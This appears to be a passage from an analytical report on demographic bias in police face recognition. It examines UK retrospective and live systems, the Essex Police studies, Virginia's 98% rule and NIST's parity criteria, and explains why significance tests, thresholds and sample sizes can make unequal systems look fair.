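| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |

The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can affect equitability more than algorithmic bias does. Its database had the same number of images from each group, so the last column also indicates the relative risk for a person from each group in the database. A white man was about three times as likely as a Black woman to be a false top candidate, even though the software is much better with white men's faces, because there were about 68 times as many searches for white men as for Black women.

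The bias is still harmful. Asian men had nearly the same risk as white men, although police searched for Asian men about a tenth as often. Black women made up 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the false candidates. Replacing the software would reduce these disparities, whereas changing whom the police search for would require them to suspect different people.

Applying a threshold moved the groups' shares of false candidates further from their shares of arrests overall, but it reduced the number of false candidates. The proportion of non-mated searches that returned a candidate fell from 100% to 13%. Black women's share of the false top candidates rose from 4% to 9%, but the number of Black women wrongly listed fell from about 4 per 100 searches to about 1. Under a condition that limited only each group's share, this change would count as a worse result.

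### The 2024 increase and its reversal

In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey used internal documents to reconstruct what the police did. In September 2024 police chiefs learned from a review by the laboratory that the software suggested more wrong matches when the picture showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month.

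The council accepted that raising the threshold greatly reduced the bias, but wrote that the change "had a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit.

There is a reasonable case for a low threshold in the first stage of an investigation, but only if reviewers reject the wrong candidates. A search that returns nobody gives the police no lead, while a wrong candidate takes a reviewer a few minutes to reject. If missing an offender is 99 times as bad as wasting those minutes, any candidate with more than a 1% chance of being the right person is worth reviewing.

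Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, asked whether the technology is useful only to those who accept its biases. He called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and added that wrong matches waste police resources.

The fall from 56% to 14% does not settle the disagreement, because potential matches can be wrong. In the laboratory's tests, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the software's correct results. If all the potential matches had been correct and the pictures had been as good as the laboratory's, that change would have reduced the 56% to about 52%. The rest of the drop must have come from wrong candidates, which would support the critics, or from correct ones that scored low because the pictures were bad, which would support the forces.

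Figures from Scotland point towards the first. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that Police Scotland made 3,813 searches of the database in 2023–24 and got 57 positive matches or leads, a rate of 1.5%. If 56% of those searches returned at least one candidate, fewer than 3 in 100 of the resulting lists produced a positive match or lead. This evidence is only suggestive, because some correct candidates may have gone unrecognised or unrecorded and one force may not be typical.

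"Fewer leads" could mean fewer solved crimes or fewer innocent people under suspicion. The police could have found out which by counting, for each group, the identifications that officers later confirmed with other evidence, before and after the change. They could also have kept the lower threshold for a trial period and recorded how many confirmed identifications scored below the higher one.

The public did not learn any of this for more than a year. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was "disappointing" that nobody had told the office about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

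The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. But the Home Office disclosed that, at the operational setting, the software returns the right person in more than 99% of mated searches. In the laboratory's test, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At 0.80, a non-mated search for a Black woman was about a hundred times as likely to return a false match as one for a white woman. The Home Office said the problem arose "in a limited set of circumstances".

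### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office had by then bought a new algorithm from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and searches. Idemia's software scores matches on a different scale. The highest score for a stranger was 3,051, and the lowest for a correct match was 3,981. Any threshold between the two, such as 3,500, gave a TPIR of 100% and an FPIR of 0% for every group.

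This is the exception the impossibility theorems allow, and it shows that nothing inherent in the volunteers' faces caused the gaps in Cognitec's results.

The gaps return if the threshold is too low or too high:

- At 2,010, the overall FPIR was 5.0%. It was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, though only the differences by age were statistically significant.
- At 7,727, the overall TPIR was 95.0%. It was 90.2% for Black women and 98.3% for Asian men. Here the differences by ethnicity and by sex were significant.

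Real searches will probably narrow the gap between the highest false score, 3,051, and the lowest correct score, 3,981. The highest false score will rise in a database of 19 million images, and blurred pictures will push some correct matches below 3,981. If the two ranges overlap, the police will again have to choose between missed suspects and false candidates. A force that lowers the threshold to get more leads could then bring back part of the bias that the new software was meant to remove.

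In December 2025 the Home Office expected to start operational testing early in 2026. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology lists Idemia among the main suppliers of face recognition to British police, but this does not prove that the national database now uses Idemia's algorithm. Inspectors reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests that Cognitec's algorithm was in use at least during their inspection.

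### Human review as a safeguard

Officials have defended the low threshold mainly on the grounds that people check the results. A trained operator compares the candidates with the picture by eye. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it and looks for other evidence. The Home Office stresses that search results are intelligence that can suggest a line of inquiry, not proof. After the laboratory's findings, the police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services to inspect how forces were using the system.

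A year earlier, the same inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to check an investigation's images against the available databases before closing it, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025). Police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one potential match. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, credits both figures to the inspectors. Reviewers therefore had to assess the results of about 216,000 searches.

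The inspectors found that the checks did not always happen. Some investigators using retrospective facial recognition (RFR), the police term for a search after an event, "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to *Guardian* coverage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Others acted on a potential match without enough corroboration. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action. Some users also submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, which make a reliable match less likely even before a reviewer is involved.

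The Information Commissioner's Office found related weaknesses when it audited five forces in 2026. It made 107 recommendations and called for clear senior oversight of the staff who use the technology, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. In November 2026 the government announced new laws and an independent watchdog for police face recognition.

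The inspectors' reported findings show that review sometimes fails, but not how often reviewers reject a wrong candidate. The laboratory didn't measure this either, because it tested the software without its operators. The police could measure it by mixing searches with known answers into reviewers' ordinary work, so that reviewers don't take special care with them.

Counting wrongful arrests is a poor substitute for such a test. By November 2025, forces had reported none from searches of the national database, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knew how many people officers had questioned after a wrong match. CaraComp lists missing records among the inspectors' findings, so some mistakes may not have been recorded. In the United States there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition by March 2026, mostly of Black people, according to the Federation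 of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. One of those arrested, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. These cases show that human reviewers can miss a wrong match, but they don't give an error rate without the total number of searches.

Reviewers also have a harder task than it may seem, because the software has already picked out the strangers who look most like the suspect. Fussey said the inspectors' report contained examples of investigators accepting the computer's suggestions at face value.

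Even good review would leave much of the inequality in place. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and reviewers reject 95% of false matches, whatever the person's race or sex. In 100,000 non-mated searches for Black women, about 9,900 return a false match, and reviewers miss 495 of them. In the same number of searches for white women, about 100 return a false match, and reviewers miss 5. Review prevents most of the harm in both groups, but there are still about 100 times as many missed false matches for Black women as for white women. To equalise the outcomes, reviewers who miss 5% of the false matches for white women could miss only about 0.05% of those for Black women.

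## Testing whether groups are treated equally enough

A small test of whether a system meets an institution's chosen fairness limits can make an unequal system look equal. Essex Police encountered this problem after commissioning two studies of its live face recognition software. The University of Cambridge found that the software recognised Black people on a watchlist significantly more often than people from other ethnic groups. The National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups.

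Essex Police had used Corsight's software since August 2024, at a match threshold of 55. According to the force's *Live Facial Recognition*, it paused deployments after receiving the Cambridge report, and the laboratory's report arrived three months later. The pause was therefore a response to only one of the two studies. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), the force's own review of how the technology affects different groups, also attributes the stop on 26 August 2025 to three false alerts in nine days.

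### Two tests of one supplier's software

In the Cambridge study, paid actors walked past police cameras during live deployments in Chelmsford. The laboratory ran its 2022 recordings through the software. Both results below are for a threshold of 55.

| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| People | 188 | 401 |
| Observations | 2,251 | 3,988 |
| Cameras | Live, February 2025 | Recorded, July and August 2022 |
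| Overall true positive identification rate (TPIR) | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Black people's TPIR minus white people's | About 10 points | 3.2 points |
| Significant difference by ethnicity | Yes | No |

Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* gives the overall Cambridge rate, and Jennings gives the 10-point gap. The Cambridge team also found that the software recognised men more often than women.

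The National Physical Laboratory broke its results down further. The false positive identification rates (FPIRs) are for a watchlist of about 180,000 images. The standard error indicates how far a measured rate is likely to be from the true one by chance.

| | TPIR | Standard error | FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 89.2% | 2.3 | 0.00% |
| Asian men | 92.4% | 2.4 | 0.22% |
| Black women | 87.8% | 2.6 | 0.83% |
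| Black men | 94.3% | 1.4 | 0.20% |
| White women | 88.8% | 2.2 | 0.00% |
| White men | 86.5% | 2.1 | 0.00% |

A higher TPIR is not necessarily an advantage. It helps a missing child, but it also makes a wanted Black man more likely to be caught than a wanted white man who walks down the same street. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* quotes Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, as saying that this "warrants further investigation".

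### Why "no significant difference" does not show equality

By the usual convention, a gap between two groups is statistically significant if chance would produce a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time when the true rates are equal. A gap that is not significant could be due to chance, or it could be real but the test was too small or too noisy to establish it.

In the laboratory's figures, the software recognised 97.4% of Black people and 94.2% of white people at a threshold of 40, and 90.8% and 87.6% at a threshold of 55. The gap was 3.2 points at both thresholds, but the variation by ethnicity was statistically significant only at 40. Results differed more from one volunteer to the next at the higher threshold, so the same gap was harder to distinguish from chance.

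A confidence interval is more informative than a pass-or-fail verdict because it gives the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well. The 95% interval for the gap between Black and white people at a threshold of 55 runs from about 1 point in white people's favour to 7 points in Black people's favour. That range includes no gap, but also gaps that many people would object to.

The result also depends on which groups the tester compares. The laboratory tested whether all six groups in the table could have the same TPIR and got a p-value of 0.15, which is the probability that chance alone would produce differences at least as large as those observed. Comparing only Black men with white men gives a gap of 7.8 points and a p-value of about 0.002. This second p-value exaggerates the evidence, because the pair was chosen after seeing the results, as the most extreme of 15 possible pairs.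 Multiplying the p-value by 15, a standard and cautious correction, raises it to roughly 0.04.

The two studies' results therefore differ less than their conclusions. Both found the software recognised Black men best. Even the difference between a 10-point gap and a 3-point gap may come largely from the overall recognition rates. In the laboratory's test, the odds of being recognised were about 1.4 times as high for Black people as for white people. If the same odds ratio held in a setting where the software recognises only half the people it should, the gap would be about 8 points.

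### Reversing the burden of proof

An ordinary significance test assumes that the groups are equal, and the tester has to disprove this. An equivalence test assumes that the gap is at least as large as a stated margin, and the system passes only if the data rule that out.

To run an equivalence test, the tester sets the margin, which is the largest acceptable gap between groups, before seeing any results, then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap. The system passes if the whole interval lies within the margin in both directions. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two tests at the 5% level, one for each direction in which the gap could be too large.

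The table applies an invented margin of 5 points to four comparisons. One comes from Mansfield's 2023 test of NeoFace, the Metropolitan Police's software. The intervals are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

| Gap in TPIR | Size | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Shown to be within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corsight at 40: men above women | 1.0 | −0.8 to 2.8 | No | Yes |
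| Corsight at 55: Black people above white people | 3.2 | −0.3 to 6.7 | No | No |
| NeoFace at 0.6: Black women below everyone else | 7 | 1 to 13 | No | No |
| Corsight at 55: Black men above white men | 7.8 | 3.6 to 12.0 | Yes, if tested alone | No |

The first three comparisons all show "no significant difference", but only the first is good evidence that the groups are treated almost equally. The second and third are inconclusive, so someone has to decide whether the police may use the system in the meantime. The police may use it under an ordinary test, because nobody has proved a gap, but must wait for better evidence under an equivalence test.

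If a system passes whenever the difference between groups is not statistically significant, a supplier does best with few volunteers and noisy data. An equivalence test gives the supplier a reason to pay for a large, careful study instead. A very large study might find a statistically significant gap of half a point, but the system would still pass because half a point is well within the margin.

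The same reasoning applies to limits. Showing that a group's FPIR is below a ceiling requires the upper end of its confidence interval to be below the ceiling, not just the measured rate. The lower end doesn't matter, because a rate lower than expected isn't a problem.

### The laboratory's definition of an equitable system

Mansfield accepts a system as performing equitably on any one of three grounds:

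- Performance does not vary between groups, for example because there were no false positives.
- Performance varies, but not to a statistically significant degree.
- The variation is inconsequential in actual use.

A system can pass on either of the first two grounds because the test gathered too little evidence. A test may produce no false positives because the software is excellent or because the test was short, and the second ground has the weakness just described. NeoFace recognised Black women 83% of the time and everyone else 90% of the time, a gap with a 95% interval from about zero to 14 points and a p-value of 0.051. The laboratory therefore judged the TPIR equitable across sex and ethnicity. Had the p-value been 0.049, the system would have failed the second ground with almost the same gap.

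The third ground is the right one to use, because it requires someone to say how much variation matters. In the Corsight report, the National Physical Laboratory condensed the definition to require that any statistically significant variation be inconsequential. It used the College of Policing's suggested limit of 1 in 1,000 false alerts as the dividing line. At a threshold of 50, Black women's FPIR was 2.67% on the list of 180,000, which scales to about 0.27% on a list of 18,000 and 0.027% on a list of 1,800. The laboratory called the software inequitable with the list of 18,000 and equitable with the list of 1,800. That makes sense for a limit, since a passer-by's risk is lower with a shorter list.

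However, the laboratory considers the consequences only after finding a significant difference. At a threshold of 55, it found none and declared the software equitable with 18,000 images. Black women's estimated FPIR at that setting is 0.083%, just under 1 in 1,000, but the standard error is as large as the estimate, so the true rate could easily be above the limit.

Essex is in a better position because its watchlists hold only about 2,000 images. At that size, the same estimate scales to about 0.009%, or 1 in 11,000, and even a rate several times higher would meet the 1 in 1,000 limit. But 0.009% would not clearly meet the stricter ceiling of 0.0089%, the rate needed for half of all alerts to be correct in the earlier watchlist example.

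A better definition would drop the first two grounds and apply the third to every group, using the upper end of the interval.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose a tester wants to detect a difference between true rates of 94% and 86%, roughly the gap between Black men and white men in the Corsight test. The tester accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of finding this one. If each person walks past the camera once, the number needed in each group is

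*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.94 × 0.06 + 0.86 × 0.14) / 0.08² ≈ 217

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call the power of the test. The middle bracket measures how much individual results vary, and 0.08 is the gap. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the required number.

The laboratory had only 51 Black men and 86 white men, but each walked past about ten times. Repeated walks measure each person's rate more precisely, but they help less than adding new people, since the software is likely to miss someone again if it has missed them once. Based on the spread of results the laboratory reports, a direct comparison could detect the gap with about 59 people per group walking ten times each, or 217 people per group walking once each. Ten walks by one person therefore provided about as much information as three or four walks by different people.

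Showing that two groups are nearly equal takes more volunteers. If the groups really have the same TPIR, and volunteers vary as much as they did in the Corsight test, a tester needs about 220 people per group, walking ten times each, for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is below 5 points. The Corsight test had only 60 Black women. Showing that the gap is below 2 points would take about 1,400 people per group.

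### What a result of zero can establish

False alerts are rarer than misses, so they need much larger tests. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no false alerts in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a result of zero, which is approximately

*r* ≈ 3 / *n*

Zero false alerts in 3,000 trials shows only that the rate is probably below 0.1%. Establishing a rate below 0.0089% takes about 34,000 trials without a false alert, run separately for each group. Even a system whose true rate was half that ceiling would probably fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of completing 34,000 trials without a false alert.

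It is easy to read too much into a small test that finds no errors. Before its first deployment, Essex tried the software on police officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities. Jennings reports that the test produced no false positives at a threshold of 45 and that the results indicated the software was safe to use at that setting. In the laboratory's much larger test, the FPIR for Black women was 5% at the same threshold, although the watchlist was far longer than any Essex uses.

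The laboratory uses a long watchlist to avoid staging tens of thousands of walks. With 180,000 images, false alerts become common enough to count, and the laboratory then scales the rate down to the length of a real list. At a threshold of 63, there were no false alerts in almost 4,000 walks. If the walks were independent, the overall rate would be below about 0.075% with the long list and 0.0075% with 18,000 images. For Black women alone, with about 600 walks, the upper limit with 18,000 images would be higher, at 0.05%. NIST found that the scaling fails for some algorithms.

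### One person, many alerts

Repeated walks are particularly misleading for false alerts, because a few people may cause most of them. In the laboratory's test at 55, three people accounted for all seven false alerts, and the published rates imply that one Black woman had five of them. Similarly, in the NeoFace test, one volunteer's photos got high scores against five strangers in the database, and Mansfield could not find out why.

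Six of the seven Corsight alerts involved Black people, who made up 28% of the volunteers. The laboratory correctly calculated a rate for each person and compared the people, which gave a p-value of 0.24. If the alerts were instead treated as independent, chance would produce six or more out of seven only about 0.2% of the time. Three people are too few to learn much from.

The Cambridge study raises the same difficulty. Four of the six false positives involved Black people, who accounted for 536 of the 2,251 observations. The report called this imbalance "unlikely to be due to chance alone" but "suggestive rather than conclusive", according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. If the six errors were independent, chance would produce four or more involving Black people about 3% of the time. But the 2,251 observations came from 188 people, about 12 each,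 and if one or two people accounted for all four errors, the evidence is much weaker. Essex Police still went too far in stating that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification, because the Cambridge study did find weak evidence of a disparity.

### Many groups and small groups

The laboratory ran eight significance tests at each threshold it examined closely, comparing TPIR and FPIR by sex, by ethnicity, by the two combined and by age. If all the groups were equal and the tests were independent, there would still be a 34% chance that at least one test came out significant. Testers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test. The laboratory chose not to, because a correction makes real differences easier to miss.

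Under the laboratory's definition, a correction would make it easier for a system to count as equitable, so testing more groups would weaken the protection for each of them. An equivalence test avoids this if the system has to pass for every group, because one unequal result fails the system however many groups are tested. But this requirement also makes good systems more likely to fail. If a system has an 80% chance of passing for each of six groups, and the results are independent, it has only a 26% chance of passing for all six. The tester therefore has to recruit enough people to make a pass for each group much more likely.

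Testing fewer groups takes less work but can hide the worst results. With Corsight's software at a threshold of 50 and the long list, the FPIR was 0.79% for women, 1.71% for Black people and 2.67% for Black women. It was 0.59% for Black men and zero for white women. Looking at sex and ethnicity separately would have underestimated the risk to Black women. The same was true of Cognitec's software on the Police National Database.

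Dividing the volunteers more finely soon leaves too few in each group. Splitting each of the six groups into four age bands would leave about 16 volunteers per subgroup. A tester can't examine every combination, but can name the few that matter most before the test and recruit extra people for them. Earlier results are a reasonable guide to which ones to choose. Black women had the lowest TPIR with NeoFace and the highest FPIR with both Corsight's and Cognitec's software, so a new test should include enough Black women to produce useful results for them.

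### From the test to the street

The overall TPIR was 89% in one study and 51% in the other, at the same threshold. The laboratory's conditions were favourable. It tested in bright weather, used high-quality watchlist photos taken on the same day as the video, and asked volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. Real watchlists contain older and worse photos, and wanted people may look down as they pass the camera.

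Differences in test conditions can also look like differences between groups. More of the Black volunteers attended on 28 July, the day with the highest TPIR, than on other days. The laboratory says this contributed to the demographic variation it measured. In the NeoFace test, the software seemed to do badly on people aged 20 or under, but most of them were police cadets who came on the most crowded day. On that day it recognised 77% of people shorter than 170 cm and 91% of taller people, probably because shorter people were hidden behind others. Spreading each group evenly across days and places would have separated the effect of age from that of crowding.

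Street use also produced an error unlike any in the laboratory's test. On 26 August 2025, the Essex system wrongly matched a passer-by to a missing child with a score of 75, whereas the highest-scoring false alert in the test scored about 61. The watchlist photo was large enough but showed the child in profile, while the laboratory's photos were taken face-on. None of the thresholds the laboratory considered would have prevented this alert.

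Records from live use can cover far more people than any test. Jennings counts 4 false alerts among about 2.6 million faces, which is strong evidence that false alerts are rare overall. But the records can't show whether the software recognises groups equally, because they don't include listed people who walk past unrecognised. Essex also checked what happened after alerts and found no disparity between groups in interventions or arrests. That doesn't address the Cambridge finding, which concerned who triggers an alert. The force also doesn't routinely record the demographic makeup of its watchlists, so it can't compare the people who trigger alerts with the people it is looking for.

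Essex resumed deployments in 2026. In the first 22, the system scanned 353,000 faces and raised 173 alerts, which led to 57 arrests, with no false matches, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests no false matches*. By the rule above, the overall rate of false alerts is probably below 1 in 118,000. If 1% of those faces belonged to Black women, the same data would show only that their rate is probably below about 1 in 1,200. To measure both errors for each group, the police would have to keep sending volunteers past the cameras, as the Cambridge team did.

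### A result borrowed from another supplier

Before it had either study, Essex relied partly on evidence about other software. In an earlier assessment, the force said it would set the threshold "at 0.6 or above" to equalise false positives across groups. According to Biometric Update, the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from the laboratory's test of NeoFace. In Big Brother Watch's *Essex Police did not conduct “detailed” testing of facial recognition* (2025), its head of research said the force had relied on "shaky evidence".

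Mansfield's recommendation of 0.6 was based on how NeoFace distributes its scores, whereas Corsight's software has its own scale from 1 to 100. Only testing could show that Corsight's software at 55 performs much like NeoFace at 0.6, with a TPIR of 89% and similar false alert rates. But NeoFace was worst at recognising Black women, while Corsight's software was worst at recognising white men.

Essex also had American results for Corsight's own software, but these dated from 2022, and the NIST figures among them came from one-to-one comparisons. In its assessment, the force stresses that the highest and lowest false match rates differed by only 0.06 percentage points, but the highest rate, for Black women, was about twice the lowest, for white women.

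Results for the right software can still be misapplied. Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, told Essex that lowering the threshold from 55 to 51 would raise identifications by 1.7% and false alarms by 0.23%, and that this was "not necessarily worth" it. The 0.23% must refer to the list of 180,000 images, because with 18,000 the whole FPIR is about 0.05% even at a threshold of 50. With a list of 2,000, the change would add roughly one false alert for every 39,000 faces, which is a much better trade-off. The Cambridge researchers had recommended a lower threshold.

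Corsight has since changed the software. Essex says Corsight confirmed that it had reduced the disparity in correct identifications and was working on further improvements. The force also raised the minimum size of the faces it accepts, both on the watchlist and from the camera. These changes may well have helped, but the force cites only Corsight's word that the gap is smaller, and measurements of the old version can't show how well the new one works for each group.

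Under Essex Police's current procedure (2026), the threshold will ordinarily be at or above the value "where no FRT System bias is detected". The permitted threshold therefore depends on the size of the test. With fewer volunteers, a tester would detect bias at fewer settings, and the force could use a lower threshold without anyone having shown that it was fair.

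## Writing a condition that can be applied and enforced

A Virginia police law that expired in July 2026 and NIST's current identity guidelines both make equal performance across groups a formal requirement for face recognition. Both include numbers, unlike the condition set by Axon's board, but a supplier could comply with either while its software performs much worse for some groups than others.

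### Virginia's 98% rule

In 2021 Virginia barred local and campus police from buying or using face recognition unless the legislature explicitly authorised it. Eight months after the ban took effect, lawmakers voted to relax it, according to Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022). The change allowed police to use the technology for listed purposes, such as identifying a suspect or a missing person, if a state purchasing office had approved the software.

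The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* required an algorithm to have at least "98 percent true positives" on one or more relevant datasets in a NIST report. It also required "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. These rules lapsed on 1 July 2026, and the 2021 ban returned.

The *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), training material for prosecutors and police from the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council, describes the rule as 98% "across all demographic groups". That would have set a minimum for each group, but the law had none. Software that finds 80% of the people in a group that makes up one-twentieth of the dataset, and 99% of everyone else, still scores 98% overall.

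The purchasing office made the first requirement stricter in the Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025), which required 98% on at least five datasets in NIST's one-to-one tests, or on three in its database-search tests. The directive gave no figure for "minimal".

The heading of the approved list includes the setting "R=1, T=0". In NIST's notation, this means a search counts as a success if the right person ranks first, with no match threshold. Such a score, like Cognitec's 99.91% in the UK tests, does not measure false positives.

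The office also told police to confirm with the vendor that they were running the approved algorithm. Police have to check this repeatedly because algorithms can update automatically. The State Police reported in 2022 that theirs did so during routine maintenance, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025).

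Police had to publish how often they ran face recognition searches, the demographics of the people they searched for, and any test results they had on differences between groups. These records might have shown whether the rule worked, but no department reported using face recognition in 2023 or 2024. However, three of 154 departments said in a survey that they had used it. Two had withheld their data to protect investigations, as the law allowed, and the third hadn't known it had to report. The state therefore had no data from which to recommend improvements.

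The law's penalties were aimed at misuse. An operator who searched for an unauthorised purpose committed a misdemeanour, but the law set no comparable penalty for supplying or using software that turned out to be unequal.

### NIST's 25% rule

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, finalized in July 2025, cover services that check people's identities online, for example when someone opens an account with a government agency. They were still the latest version a year later, when the Kantara Initiative was publishing its criteria for certifying identity services under them, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

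The volume on enrolment, the step where a new user proves who they are, first sets limits on error rates. For one-to-one comparison, the false match rate (FMR) must be at most 1 in 10,000 and the false non-match rate (FNMR) at most 1 in 100. A service may also search its database for people already enrolled under another name. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) for those searches must be at most 1 in 1,000, tested on a database at least 90% as large as the real one. A person has to review a match before the service turns anyone away.

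The guidelines then add a parity criterion, under which performance for any demographic group may be at most 25% worse than for the overall population. For example, if the overall FNMR is 0.6%, no group's may exceed 0.75%. The service must also use one fixed match threshold for everybody, have independent bodies test its algorithms periodically, assess performance in conditions close to real use, and publish the results.

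This is much more definite than "minimal", and it is strict. In NIST's 2022 results, the worst region's FMR was at least six times the geometric mean for every algorithm. But the guidelines list sex, age and skin tone as the categories to consider, not ethnicity or region of birth. A tester who groups people by skin tone may put many East Asians and Europeans together, which could hide much of a gap like the 200-fold one NIST found between East Asian and Eastern European women.

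How much inequality the 25% rule allows depends on group sizes. If two groups are equally large, one can have an FNMR 1.25 times the overall rate and the other 0.75 times, which makes the first group's rate 1.67 times the second's. A group that makes up 80% of users can account for all the false rejections and still pass, because its FNMR is then exactly 1.25 times the overall rate. Like other ratio rules, this one can also exclude software that is better for every group than software it allows.

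The overall FMR also depends on which strangers the tester pairs. If the overall figure includes pairs of people who differ in sex and age, while each group's figure covers only pairs from that group, every group's FMR can be well above the overall FMR. In Grother's Innovatrics example, even young Polish men had about twice the overall FMR. The guidelines don't specify which pairs to use, and leave the test method to the international standards they cite.

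They also compare measured rates without requiring a confidence interval. Suppose a group's true FNMR is 0.6%, the same as the overall rate. For an 80% chance of showing that it is below 0.75%, the tester needs about

(1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.006 × 0.994 / 0.0015² ≈ 16,400

people from that group, making one attempt each. (The 1.645 replaces the earlier 1.96 because only an error in one direction matters.) With a few hundred people per group, chance largely decides who passes.

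Some failures don't count towards either error rate. A remote service must check that its camera is pointed at a live person and not a photograph or a mask. The guidelines limit how often this check may accept a fake, but not how often it may reject a real person. A service could therefore turn away far more people from one group at this stage without affecting its FNMR.

A companion NIST volume has a simpler rule for logging in. The FMR must be 1 in 10,000 or better "for all demographic groups". Because this limit applies to each group separately, a supplier gains nothing by making the software worse for the best-served group. NIST only recommends an FNMR below 5% and gives no separate figure for each group. However, users must always have another way to log in, which makes a false rejection less serious.

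| | Virginia, 2022 to 2026 | NIST, enrolment | NIST, logging in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | True positives | FMR and FNMR, or FPIR for searches | FMR (FNMR recommended) |
| Groups | Race, skin tone, ethnicity, gender | Sex, age, skin tone | Sex, skin tone |
| Permitted gap | "Minimal" | 25% worse than overall | None stated, but each group must meet the FMR limit |
| Setting | Any "relevant" NIST dataset | Close to real use | Impostors who make no effort to resemble the user |
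| Tester | NIST | Independent body | Not specified |

Neither volume requires results for combinations such as older women with dark skin. Both require testers to consider the listed categories only "when these factors affect biometric performance", which nobody can know without testing. The 25% rule may not cover database searches, because it applies to "biometric verification technologies" and verification normally means one-to-one comparison.

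### Reporting the results and enforcing the limits

NIST sets the permitted gap itself and requires enrolment services to follow ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024 when they test for differences between groups. But the standard's two summary measures, the ratio of worst to geometric mean and the Gini coefficient, do not alone show whether any group met the limit of 1 in 10,000.

A report that others can check should give, for each group, the number of people tested, the number of errors, and the error rate with its confidence interval. It should also state the match threshold, the software version and, for a search, the size of the database. NIST lets services publish a summary instead, as long as it covers the required measures and the groups tested.

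Someone also needs the power to act on the report. In Britain, police forces have largely set their own conditions. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes specific statutory powers and obligations for the police and other public bodies that use face recognition. A new independent body would take over and expand the work of existing overseers, with powers to monitor compliance and "enforce standards".

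These are high-level proposals, not yet law, and the framework is also meant to help police adopt new technology. The new body could make a large difference if Parliament or the regulator writes standards it can apply. It would have little to enforce under a standard like Essex's current one, which a force can meet by testing fewer people.

### Axon after 2019

An advisory board supported Axon's condition, but no regulator enforced it. In 2022 Barry Friedman, a former chair of the board, and seven other members resigned over the company's plans for a drone carrying a Taser, according to an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado. They did not resign over face recognition, but Axon still lost eight of the people best placed to judge whether a product met the board's condition.

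The trial that began in Edmonton in December 2025 used two watchlists. One held 6,341 people whom police had flagged as, for example, violent or likely to escape, and the other held 724 people with serious criminal warrants. About 50 officers wore the cameras, only in daylight. They did not learn of any matches during their shifts, and trained colleagues reviewed the results later.

Smith, Axon's chief executive, called this "early-stage field research" and not a product launch. He argued that face recognition had become much more accurate since 2019, and that testing it in real conditions would reveal what safeguards it needs. Axon added that a person must review every match. But it acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle "can disproportionately impact accuracy for darker-skinned individuals".

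Friedman replied that Axon should publish its evaluations and that he wanted more evidence of improvement since the board's verdict. He objected to this pilot's lack of transparency and accountability, not to a pilot as such. He also said the decision to go ahead should not be left to police agencies and "certainly not" to vendors.

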